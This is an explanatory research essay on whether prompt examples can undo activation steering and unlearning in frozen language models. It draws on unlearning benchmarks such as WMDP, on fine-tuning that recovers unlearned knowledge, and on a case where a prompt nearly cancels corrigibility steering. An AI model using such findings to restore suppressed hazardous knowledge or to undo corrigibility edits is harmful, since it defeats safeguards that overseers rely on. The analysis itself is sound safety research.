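# Can in-context learning undo activation steering and unlearning in a frozen language model?

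## What steering and unlearning change, and what it would mean to undo them

Activation steering and unlearning both change how a trained language model behaves. Steering changes the numbers the model computes as it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to them. It doesn't change the weights, which are the parameters set by training. Unlearning does change the weights, so that the model no longer shows certain knowledge. Researchers use these edits to suppress hazardous knowledge, private data, copyrighted text and bad habits such as flattery. Further training often brings unlearned knowledge back. It is less clear whether text in the prompt can also reverse an edit in a frozen model, one whose weights don't change during use. The answer depends on what each edit changes and what counts as undoing it.

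### From context to the next token

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The context is all the text before that next token, including instructions, examples, the question, and any part of the answer the model has already generated.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation as a running total. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer then computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at a given layer and token is the activation that steering edits.

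Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the current token it looks back over the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies some of what they hold. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each position separately. For any one position, then:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a matrix turns the final activation into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, which is added to the context, and the process repeats.

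In this design, earlier text can influence a prediction only through attention, because nothing else carries information across positions. Whatever one layer adds to the sum stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading a value and writing its negative. A model could in principle cancel an experimenter's added vector in the same way, though the hints do not show that it would.

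In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples or information in its context, without any change to its weights. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, use the harmless task of translating English words into Spanish. Their prompt lists word pairs such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", then ends with a new English word for the model to translate. Each worked example is called a shot. The model fails at the task when the same words are paired wrongly, for example "dog" with "gato", so the correct pairings matter, not just the presence of Spanish words.

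### Steering

The usual recipe for a steering vector needs two sets of texts: P, where the behaviour of interest appears, and N, where it does not. The experimenter runs the model on both and records the activation a(x) for each text x at one chosen layer. The vector is the difference of the means:

d = (mean of a(x) over P) − (mean of a(x) over N)

The subtraction cancels much of what the two sets have in common, leaving a direction d that points roughly from the absence of the behaviour to its presence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the edit as h′ = h + m·d, where h is the activation and m sets the strength. A negative m moves the activation in the opposite direction.

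Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the final answer letter. One vector represents sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When a user proposes eating only dessert, the model calls this a great idea with the vector added, and warns about sugar and fat with it subtracted.

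Removing a direction is a different operation, although it often starts from the same d. Rescaling d to length 1 gives r, and the edit, in the form that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives for it, is:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

Here rᵀh measures how far the activation extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Suppose an activation extends 3 units along r. Adding 2 units makes it 5. If examples in the context lower the starting value to 1, adding 2 units gives 3 again, so the context has cancelled the addition. Removal gives 0 from either starting value. According to *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), removal applies at every token position and every layer, so context cannot undo it by increasing the activation along r. It would have to produce the same output through other directions.

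### Unlearning

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, the material to remove, and usually a retain set, the material to keep. Training then balances a loss on the forget set against a loss on the retain set. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal result as a model that behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data. Retraining from scratch would achieve this, but it takes too much compute to be practical for large models. Four methods that need less compute recur in the experiments on in-context learning.

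Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse at every step. The method has no built-in stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon lost all general usefulness and produced gibberish.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is meant to remedy the collapse caused by gradient ascent (GA). It pushes less strongly against a forget-set answer as the model's probability for that answer falls relative to the original model's. According to the NPO paper's theoretical analysis, models drift towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under GA.

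Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the weights until forget-set text produces activations close to a random vector at an intermediate layer. A second term in the loss keeps activations on ordinary text near their original values.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces erasure of language memory (ELM). This method compares the original model's predictions for a text labelled as an expert's with its predictions for the same text labelled as a novice's. It then trains small add-on matrices in the early layers to move the model towards the novice's predictions.

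RMU resembles steering that is built into the weights and tied to a topic. GA and NPO penalize certain outputs without specifying which internal change should suppress them. So the same context is unlikely to work equally well against all of these methods.

The standard test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). It has four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote questions on knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge and filtered out the sensitive material itself. A successful method lowers the score to about 25% and leaves scores unchanged on general tests such as MMLU, a broad academic test. Gandikota and colleagues report that the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 64.4% to 30.5% with RMU and to 29.7% with ELM,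 while its MMLU score dropped by no more than two points. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their RMU run lowered the biosecurity score only from 71.3% to 46.2%.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, got the same Llama model down to 27% with RMU, so the result seems to depend heavily on tuning. They also show that a score near 25% reveals little about what unlearning changed. NPO reached 28%, but the methods differed much more when Fan and colleagues removed the options and had the models write their own answers. The share of answers containing the correct one was 0.70 for the original model, 0.16 after RMU, 0.02 after NPO and 0.38 after ELM. NPO's low figure partly reflects damage to the model's ability to write, since its free answers were often malformed text. NPO had also lowered the scores of all four answer letters together, whereas RMU had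 mostly changed their ranking. If a multiple-choice score recovers after a change of context, the model could therefore have regained the knowledge or only the ability to pick a letter.

### Why anyone would expect context to work

The suspicion comes from fine-tuning, which is a little further training. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split facts that a model had unlearned into five parts, choosing the facts so that knowing some would not help the model guess the others. They then retrained the model on four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). For knowledge that came from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, at settings where the model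 lost little of its other knowledge.

Deeb and Roger used randomly generated birthdays to check whether retraining had simply taught the model the answers. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on some of them after retraining on the others. But when Deeb and Roger first trained a model on the birthdays and then unlearned them, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. The 88% recovery therefore applies to knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that matters most for hazardous material. For that knowledge, it is hard to avoid their conclusion that unlearning had mostly hidden the facts and left them in the weights.

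Fine-tuning can bring back unlearned words even when the training text leaves them out. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after fine-tuning. Across this test and a similar one with invented authors, the missing words came back more than 70% of the time after shallow unlearning, and less often after deeper unlearning.

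Fine-tuning uses a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight, so it can't be applied to a frozen model. In-context learning could still have the same effect if reading examples works like training on them, an idea known as implicit gradient descent. Hu and colleagues thought it conceivable that in-context learning could do what their fine-tuning did, but they did not test it. The fine-tuning results show that the facts are often still in the model after unlearning, which in-context recovery would require, but we don't yet know whether text alone can recover them.

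### An edit that repeats and an edit that is over

Steering acts at every token for as long as the experimenter leaves it on, so a context that overcomes it for one token has to overcome it again for the next. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so switching the vector off restores the original model completely.

Unlearning changes the weights once, before inference, so no ongoing intervention counteracts the context as the model runs. But the model no longer has its original weights, so in-context learning can only use what remains after unlearning.

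The positions where steering is applied also matter. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only at positions after the prompt, so the model processes any examples in the prompt unsteered. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, adding emotion directions to the text under study but not to the surrounding prompt. When a direction is removed at all positions, the edit also affects how the model processes the examples. Two experiments that both report "in-context learning under steering" may therefore have tested rather different things.

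### Three senses of "undo"

In the weakest sense, an edit is undone when the edited model, given some context, answers as the unedited model would. Panickssery and colleagues report a case of this, though they were not looking for one. They steered Llama 2 13B Chat towards corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction or modification. On 50 test questions, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83. With the steering vector still on, a system prompt (a standing instruction at the head of the context) telling the model to behave the opposite way lowered it to 0.59. The same prompt lowered the unsteered model's average only from 0.57 to 0.53. Judged by output alone, the prompt very nearly undid the steering, but it contained only an instruction and no worked examples.

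In a stronger sense, undoing an edit means returning the activations to what the unedited model would compute from the same context, in a form that later layers use. For unlearning, only the activations can return, since a frozen model's weights don't change. Matching output is poor evidence that this has happened. Shih and colleagues took prompts with wrongly paired examples and restored the right answers with a steering vector built from correct prompts. If the vector worked by recreating the model's natural state at that layer, then copying in the real activation from a correct prompt should have worked too. Doing so gave less than 2% of the gain that came from copying the activations at that layer and all later ones. The effective vectors were 77 times the size of the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they had little effect when scaled down to natural size. Shih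 and colleagues tested only two pairings of model and task, chosen because steering worked well there, but the results still show that a model can give the right answer without returning to its natural state.

They also give an example of better evidence. In models trained to write out the running state of a small puzzle, they changed the stored value of one step without changing the visible text. The next step followed from the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. A claim that context has restored an internal state should pass a similar test showing that later computation depends on the restored value.

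In the most demanding sense, undoing steering or unlearning means that the reversal lasts after the examples are removed from the context. One can test this by deleting the examples and asking again. Fine-tuning passes this test because it changes the weights, and Deeb and Roger's retrained models answer the held-out questions with no special prompt. A frozen model gives the same probabilities as before for the same input, so the examples can have a lasting effect only through text that is still in the context, such as answers the model wrote while the examples were there.

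## The view that context trains the model without changing its weights

If in-context learning is implicit gradient descent, a forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers) computes what a training step on the examples in the context would have computed. A prompt full of suitable examples should then gradually undo an edit, much as fine-tuning does. The best argument for this view starts with a model small enough to check by hand.

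### One training step by hand

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w·x. It has two examples to learn from, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and both fit w = 2. The weight starts at 0. Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures the error. Here it is the squared error, averaged over the N examples and halved:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The halving only tidies the gradient, which is the slope of the loss:

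gradient = (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

At w = 0 the model's errors on the two examples are −2 and −4, so the gradient is (−2·1 − 4·2)/2 = −5. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate from the weight, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the weight goes from 0 to 1. This one step raises the prediction for the query, a new input of 3, from 0 to 3, which is halfway to the correct answer of 6. The loss on the two examples falls from 5 to 1.25.

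### The same step from one layer of attention

An attention layer can arrive at the same 3 without touching w, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). When the weight starts at 0, the prediction after one step is:

prediction = (η/N) Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x_query)

where η is the learning rate. Each term multiplies an example's answer by how well its input matches the query. Attention computes a sum of this kind. The layer derives a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each earlier one. It multiplies each key by the query to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores.

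In the construction, each example is one token that holds both x and y, and the query token holds (3, 0), with the answer left blank. Von Oswald and colleagues choose the layer's matrices so that keys and queries are simply the x entries, and each value is the error w₀·x − y that the starting weight w₀ makes on that example. With w₀ = 0:

| Example | Key | Value | Score (key × 3) | Value × score |
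|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The layer multiplies the total, −30, by η/N = 0.1 and adds the result to the blank entry, which becomes −3. The model's last step flips the sign and gives 3.

The layer also updates the example tokens. Their answers change from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain with a weight of 1. A second identical layer therefore takes a second step and gives 4.5, and a third gives 5.25. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same predictions, with weights of 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

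This layer is simpler than a real one in two ways. It uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. It also assumes that x and y share a token, whereas in text a question and its answer occupy different tokens. The second simplification matters little, because an earlier attention layer can copy each answer into the same token as its input. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model with x and y in separate tokens, its final loss matched that of one step of gradient descent, as expected if the first layer did the copying.

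### What small transformers learn

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones so closely that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. The layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. If the layer had learned a different algorithm that agreed with gradient descent only on familiar problems, I would expect it to get worse in a different way.

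Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at every step so that the problem becomes easier to solve. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, supply some of the theory. They prove that for one linear-attention layer and random regression problems with normally distributed inputs, the weights with the lowest average error perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. In their solution the step size in direction i is:

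1 / [ ((n+1)/n)·λᵢ + (1/n)·Σλₖ ]

where n is the number of examples and λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1. With 20 examples the step sizes are 0.22 and 0.77. With only two examples they shrink to 0.12 and 0.25. So the best layer takes shorter steps where the inputs vary more, and shorter steps everywhere when it has little data. For deeper models Ahn and colleagues prove less. They identify settings where training could come to rest, which correspond to several preconditioned steps, and three-layer models in their experiments converged to these settings with a loss close to zero.

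Softmax attention matches plain gradient descent less closely than linear attention does. If the prompt lists every example twice, the sum in a linear layer with fixed weights doubles, as if the learning rate had doubled. The output of a softmax layer doesn't change, because its attention shares still add up to one. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) found that small softmax transformers that classify points approximated a gradient step in which nearby examples count for more and the learning rate adapts to the context. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a softmax layer trained to imitate plain gradient descent instead learned gradient descent with a rescaled step.

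*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) reports that softmax and linear attention make the same predictions in the limit of an infinitely long context, at least for normally distributed data. But *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a task where a softmax head cannot represent the required update exactly. On that task, softmax models stopped improving early, while linear models eventually matched the performance of the algorithm they were learning from.

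A model can also fit examples without gradient descent. The one-weight problem has a direct solution, w = Σxy/Σx² = 10/5 = 2, and *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) studies linear-attention transformers that solve regression this way. The exact algorithm may not matter much for steering and unlearning, because any procedure that fits the examples will move the prediction against an edit that the examples contradict. The larger gap is between these models, which are given only small numerical problems, and language models, for which Dai and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar account.

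### Context as a change to the MLP's weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a route that needs neither regression nor linear attention. Consider one layer of a transformer, where attention feeds an MLP that begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. At some token, let a be the attention output without the context and a_C the output with it. With the context, the MLP computes W·a_C. To get the same result from a alone, the MLP would need a changed matrix W + ΔW such that:

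(W + ΔW)·a = W·a_C

One solution is:

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². Adding W·a then gives W·a_C, as required. The rest of the MLP receives the same input, so it produces the same output. This requires only that a isn't zero.

Consider a two-dimensional example. Let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let the attention output without the context be a = (1, 1), and suppose the context changes it to a_C = (3, 1). With the context, the MLP computes W·(3, 1) = (5, 1). The difference a_C − a is (2, 0), and W·(2, 0) = (2, 0). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so W + ΔW has rows (2, 3) and (0, 1). Applying W + ΔW to the original (1, 1) gives (5, 1), the same result as W with the context.

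The update has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It acts only on the part of an input that lies along a, so it has no effect on an input at right angles to a, such as (1, −1). Other matrices also satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP and goes straight into the running total. Dherin and colleagues handle this with a second correction, which adds the vector a_C − a to the layer's output, the same operation as steering. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) look for one fixed vector to stand in for an instruction at many tokens. The best choice by squared error is the average of the shifts that the instruction causes. A steering vector is likewise a difference of average activations.

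The identity also holds for more complex transformers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every token position and to a more realistic layer design. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current open models. Goldwaser and colleagues ran a small Gemma 3 model without the prompt, using equivalent weights computed for each token, and it produced the same text as the original model did with the prompt. With less precise 16-bit arithmetic, only 87.5% of tokens matched, but a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

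### Cancelling an edit

If context and steering both add vectors to the activation, one can cancel the other. With the same W, suppose the MLP receives (1, 1) and computes (3, 1) when there is no context or steering. Adding the steering vector (2, 0) between the attention and the MLP changes the MLP's input to (3, 1) and its output to (5, 1). If examples in the context then shift the attention output by (−2, 0), the MLP again receives (1, 1) and computes (3, 1), and the running total returns to its unsteered value. The context has the same effect on the steered model as adding a ΔW with rows (−0.6, −0.2) and (0, 0) to W, because applying W + ΔW to (3, 1) also gives (3, 1).

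This proves only that cancellation is possible. No theorem guarantees that a given context produces the shift (−2, 0). The context might instead produce (−0.5, 0) and weaken the steering a little, (0, 1) and leave it unchanged, or (2, 0) and double it. The identity holds in each case because it translates whatever shift occurs into a weight update, but it doesn't predict the shift. This kind of cancellation also works only against an added vector, not the removal of a direction.

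Unlearning is harder to cancel exactly. Suppose it changes the first row of W from (1, 2) to (1, 0). For a token with attention output (1, 1), the MLP now computes (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). A context that shifts the attention output by (2, 0) restores the (3, 1). But the shift also stays in the running total, because unlearning added nothing there for it to cancel. The same shift would also introduce an error at a token with attention output (2, 0), where unlearning made no difference.

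The formula also limits what context can restore, because ΔW is always W times another matrix, and W here is the matrix as unlearning left it. If unlearning had set the second row of W to zero, the second row of ΔW would also be zero, whatever the context. The implied update can use what the MLP still computes in new ways, but it can't restore a computation that the MLP has lost. Editing the weights could also damage the learning procedure itself, since the attention weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction store both the starting weight and the learning rate. An edit that halved the learning rate would cut the first prediction from 3 to 1.5.

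### A different update for every token

Fine-tuning produces a single weight change that applies to every input. The update in Dherin and colleagues' identity is specific to one token, because it depends on that token's a and a_C. In the two-dimensional example, the ΔW that reproduces the context's effect at (1, 1) does nothing at a token whose attention output is (1, −1), even if the context shifts that token just as much. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the weights for each new token.

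How much this matters in practice depends on whether the updates for different tokens are similar. Mazzawi and colleagues tested this by replacing a prompt with a single fixed set of changes to the weights of Gemma 3 1B. On adding or multiplying short lists of numbers, the changed model scored 100% without the instruction, matching the original model with the instruction. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 92.7% on translating French words into English, and from 79% to 47.6% on naming a country's capital. So a context can act almost like one fixed weight change for some tasks, but much less so for others. Recalling capitals is the closest of these tasks to what unlearning targets, though results from one small model can't show that this holds for factual recall in general.

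The update also lasts only as long as the context. Without the context, a_C equals a, and the formula gives ΔW = 0.

### Which loss the update lowers

As the model reads more of the context, the implied weights change from token to token. Dherin and colleagues show how to write each change as a gradient step, but any sequence of changes can be written this way, so this doesn't prove that the model is training itself. For example, a weight that goes from 1 to 5 has taken a gradient step on the loss −4w with a learning rate of 1. If it then goes from 5 to 2, it has taken a step on the loss 3w. Both losses come from the changes they are meant to explain, and neither measures success at any task. Dherin and colleagues make the same point, and their identity holds even for an untrained network reading arbitrary text.

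Showing that a meaningful loss goes down takes separate evidence, and some exists for regression. With suitable weights and linear attention, Dherin and colleagues' update reduces to one gradient step on the squared error, as in the earlier construction. They also compared the implied updates of a transformer trained on regression problems with real fine-tuning on the same examples. Both lowered the error on new inputs at a similar rate, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. For language models, Goldwaser and colleagues warn that their equivalence doesn't show that the model carries out any such learning algorithm.

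Even if a language model does lower a real loss as it reads, that loss measures how well the model fits the context. It doesn't measure distance from the unedited model. Return to the model with one weight, and suppose training had set it to 2 before an edit moved it to 0. One gradient step at a learning rate of 0.2 then gives:

| Examples in the context | Gradient at w = 0 | Weight after one step |
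|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | −5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −2) and (2, −4) | 5 | −1 |

Only the first context counteracts the edit. The second fits the edited model's predictions, so the weight doesn't change, and the third moves the weight further from 2. Von Oswald and colleagues suppose that the corresponding loss in a language model is its error in predicting the context. A model steered towards flattery should be bad at predicting conversations in which an assistant keeps correcting its users, so a gradient from those conversations would oppose the steering. A gradient from a page about the weather would do little to oppose it, because the steering should barely affect how well the model predicts that page.

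The evidence against an edit can be indirect. Suppose a model with two inputs predicts s·(2x₁ + 2x₂), and unlearning changed the factor s from 1 to 0. The context contains one example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with the answer 2, which gives no information about the effect of x₂. One gradient step at the same learning rate raises s to 0.8, so the prediction for x₂ = 1 alone rises from 0 to 1.6, compared with 2 before unlearning. If unlearning had instead set only the weight on x₂ to 0, the same example would not have changed that weight. Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning brought back facts that were missing from the retraining data, which suggests that unlearning in real models is often more like setting the shared factor to 0. Related text in a prompt could then bring back an answer it doesn't contain, provided that reading the text produces a gradient for the shared factor.

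## The view that context is evidence and an edit shifts the starting belief

Examples in a prompt may also work as evidence about what kind of text the prompt is. A language model is trained on many kinds of text, and predicting the next word requires inferring which kind it has been given. On this view, in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt, and need not resemble a training step. Steering a model away from a behaviour lowers the behaviour's initial probability, and examples of the behaviour raise it again. Whether the behaviour returns depends on how far the edit lowered that probability and how much each example raises it.

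### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". OpenAI hadn't trained it to learn from lists of examples. But short biographies tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognises a biography can predict its next word better. Xie and colleagues call a hidden property of this kind a concept. In their account, the model averages over all the concepts that the prompt might come from:

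p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the second factor:

p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) · p(concept)

Here p(concept) is the prior, the probability of the concept before the model has read anything. The likelihood, p(prompt | concept), measures how well the concept fits the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept has a prior of 1% and that each example is ten times more probable under it than under the only alternative. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by ten. The probability rises from 1% to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three, so evidence that accumulates steadily can change the answer quite suddenly.

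Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one for the concept behind the prompt. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. It also assumes that each example provides enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by abrupt transitions between examples, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" that no ordinary biography would make. Longer examples make this second condition easier to meet.

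They tested the idea on small models trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came from five concepts, each with its own rules for which tokens tend to follow others. Accuracy rose with the length of the examples and with their number, up to 64. In-context learning failed when all the training text came from one concept, and also when the prompt followed a concept outside the five. In these models, examples could only select among concepts supplied by training. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, a concept with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so examples can work against an edit that lowers a concept's prior but not one that deletes the concept.

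### A formula for steering and examples together

Bigelow and colleagues extended this account to steering. They reduce the possible concepts to two: a target c, such as a certain personality, and everything else. It is then convenient to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of c divided by the probability of the alternative. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 2 to 88% and −4 to 1.8%. The function σ converts them back:

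probability = σ(log-odds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Their paper switches between two sign conventions for σ, and under this one more examples of c raise its probability. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so it adds log-odds, and the result is a sum of three terms:

log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the starting log-odds of the behaviour, with no steering and no examples. It is negative when the model rarely shows the behaviour.

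The term a·m is the effect of steering at strength m. It rests on the assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and that the log-odds rise linearly as the activation moves along that direction. Adding m·d moves the activation the same distance for every prompt, so it shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues call this a change in the prior because it doesn't depend on what the context contains. The name is partly a matter of choice, since a fixed piece of evidence added to every prompt would have the same effect. The substantive claim is that steering shifts the log-odds as much at 100 shots as at none.

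The last term is the evidence from N shots. If every example counted equally, this term would be proportional to N. Earlier work on long prompts had found slower growth, and Bigelow and colleagues build that finding in. They assume that the part of the model's prediction error that more examples can remove shrinks as a power law, to A/n^α at the nth example. Adding up these amounts from the first example to the Nth gives approximately:

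A · N^(1−α) / (1−α)

Writing γ for A/(1−α) gives γN^(1−α). With α = 0.5, the first 4 shots contribute as much as the next 12. This discount on later shots doesn't come from Bayes' rule, because a reasoner that weighed two fixed concepts and treated the examples as independent would add the same amount for each one. Bigelow and colleagues include the discount because language models behave that way, so α describes the behaviour without explaining it.

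The target behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass 0. Setting the sum to 0 and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model already favours the behaviour without any examples.

### A worked example

Take the invented values b = −4, a = 2, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, which make the evidence from N shots 0.5·√N. Without steering, the crossover comes when 0.5·√N reaches 4, at 64 shots. Steering at m = −1 lowers the starting point to −6 and moves the crossover to 144 shots. At m = −2 the starting point is −8 and the crossover is at 256. The probability of the behaviour is then:

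| Shots | No steering | m = −1 | m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 12% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 64 | 50% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 144 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

The first unit of opposing steering takes 80 extra shots to offset, and the second takes 112. If every example counted equally (α = 0), the crossovers would come at 8, 12 and 16 shots, so each unit would take 4 extra shots to offset. The edit is therefore harder to undo when each additional example counts for less.

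The number of shots needed to undo the steering depends on whether the steered model is compared with the unsteered model before any shots or after the same number of shots. At m = −2, 64 shots bring the steered model's probability back to 1.8%, where the unsteered model starts, but the same 64 shots bring the unsteered model to 50%. The steered model stays exactly 4 behind in log-odds, however long the context. At 1,024 shots, the unsteered and steered models have log-odds of 12 and 8, or probabilities of 99.999% and 99.97%, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

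Here the context outweighs the edit without reducing it, whereas a gradient step in the one-weight regression model halved the distance between the edited weight and its original value. The formula therefore covers only the weakest sense of "undo", and models that give the same answers can still have different internal states. The formula also applies only to added vectors, not to the removal of a direction.

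### Tests on personas and relabelled sentiment

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They used questionnaires that each contain 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three of these correspond to psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two to nihilistic outlooks. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to say yes isn't mistaken for the persona. The context contained up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the persona.

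For each questionnaire, they tested every combination of 25 different numbers of shots and 29 steering strengths, averaging the model's probability of a persona-consistent answer over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted a, b, γ and α to the 725 averages. To check the fit, they left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. The predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average over the five questionnaires. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97.

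The probability rose along an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) or steering strength increased. The model needed more examples to adopt the persona when steering opposed it and fewer when steering supported it. With enough examples, the probability neared its ceiling at every steering strength in the fitted range, even against opposing steering. That range was −3 to 3 for the first three questionnaires and −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilistic ones.

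The formula also worked on a task without personas. The model had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples rotated the labels, so each word took on another's meaning. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than for the personas. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

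Two other models of similar size gave much the same results on the personas. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 and 0.97 for the crossover points alone. The formula also fitted the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, but that model began to match the personas after only a few examples. If larger models generally learn more from each example, context may overcome steering more easily in them, though a single model of that size is weak evidence.

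These fits are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the test is less demanding than the correlations suggest, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each questionnaire and model. They could predict the effect of an untried steering strength on a behaviour they had already measured, which is much easier than predicting a new behaviour. The averages also give little information about any single prompt.

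Correlations between probabilities are also a weak test of whether the gap in log-odds stays constant. Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% look the same on a graph, but their log-odds differ by 2.3. If a long context gradually weakened the steering, much of the difference would appear at probabilities near 100%, where these data could hardly reveal it. The experiments' support for a constant shift is strongest in the middle of the range, around the crossover.

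### Where the formula breaks down

In real models, examples can't overcome steering of every strength, although the formula predicts that enough of them would. When Bigelow and colleagues raised the strength beyond the fitted range, up to 10 in either direction, the probability of a persona-consistent answer moved towards 50%, the level of random guessing, even with very long contexts.

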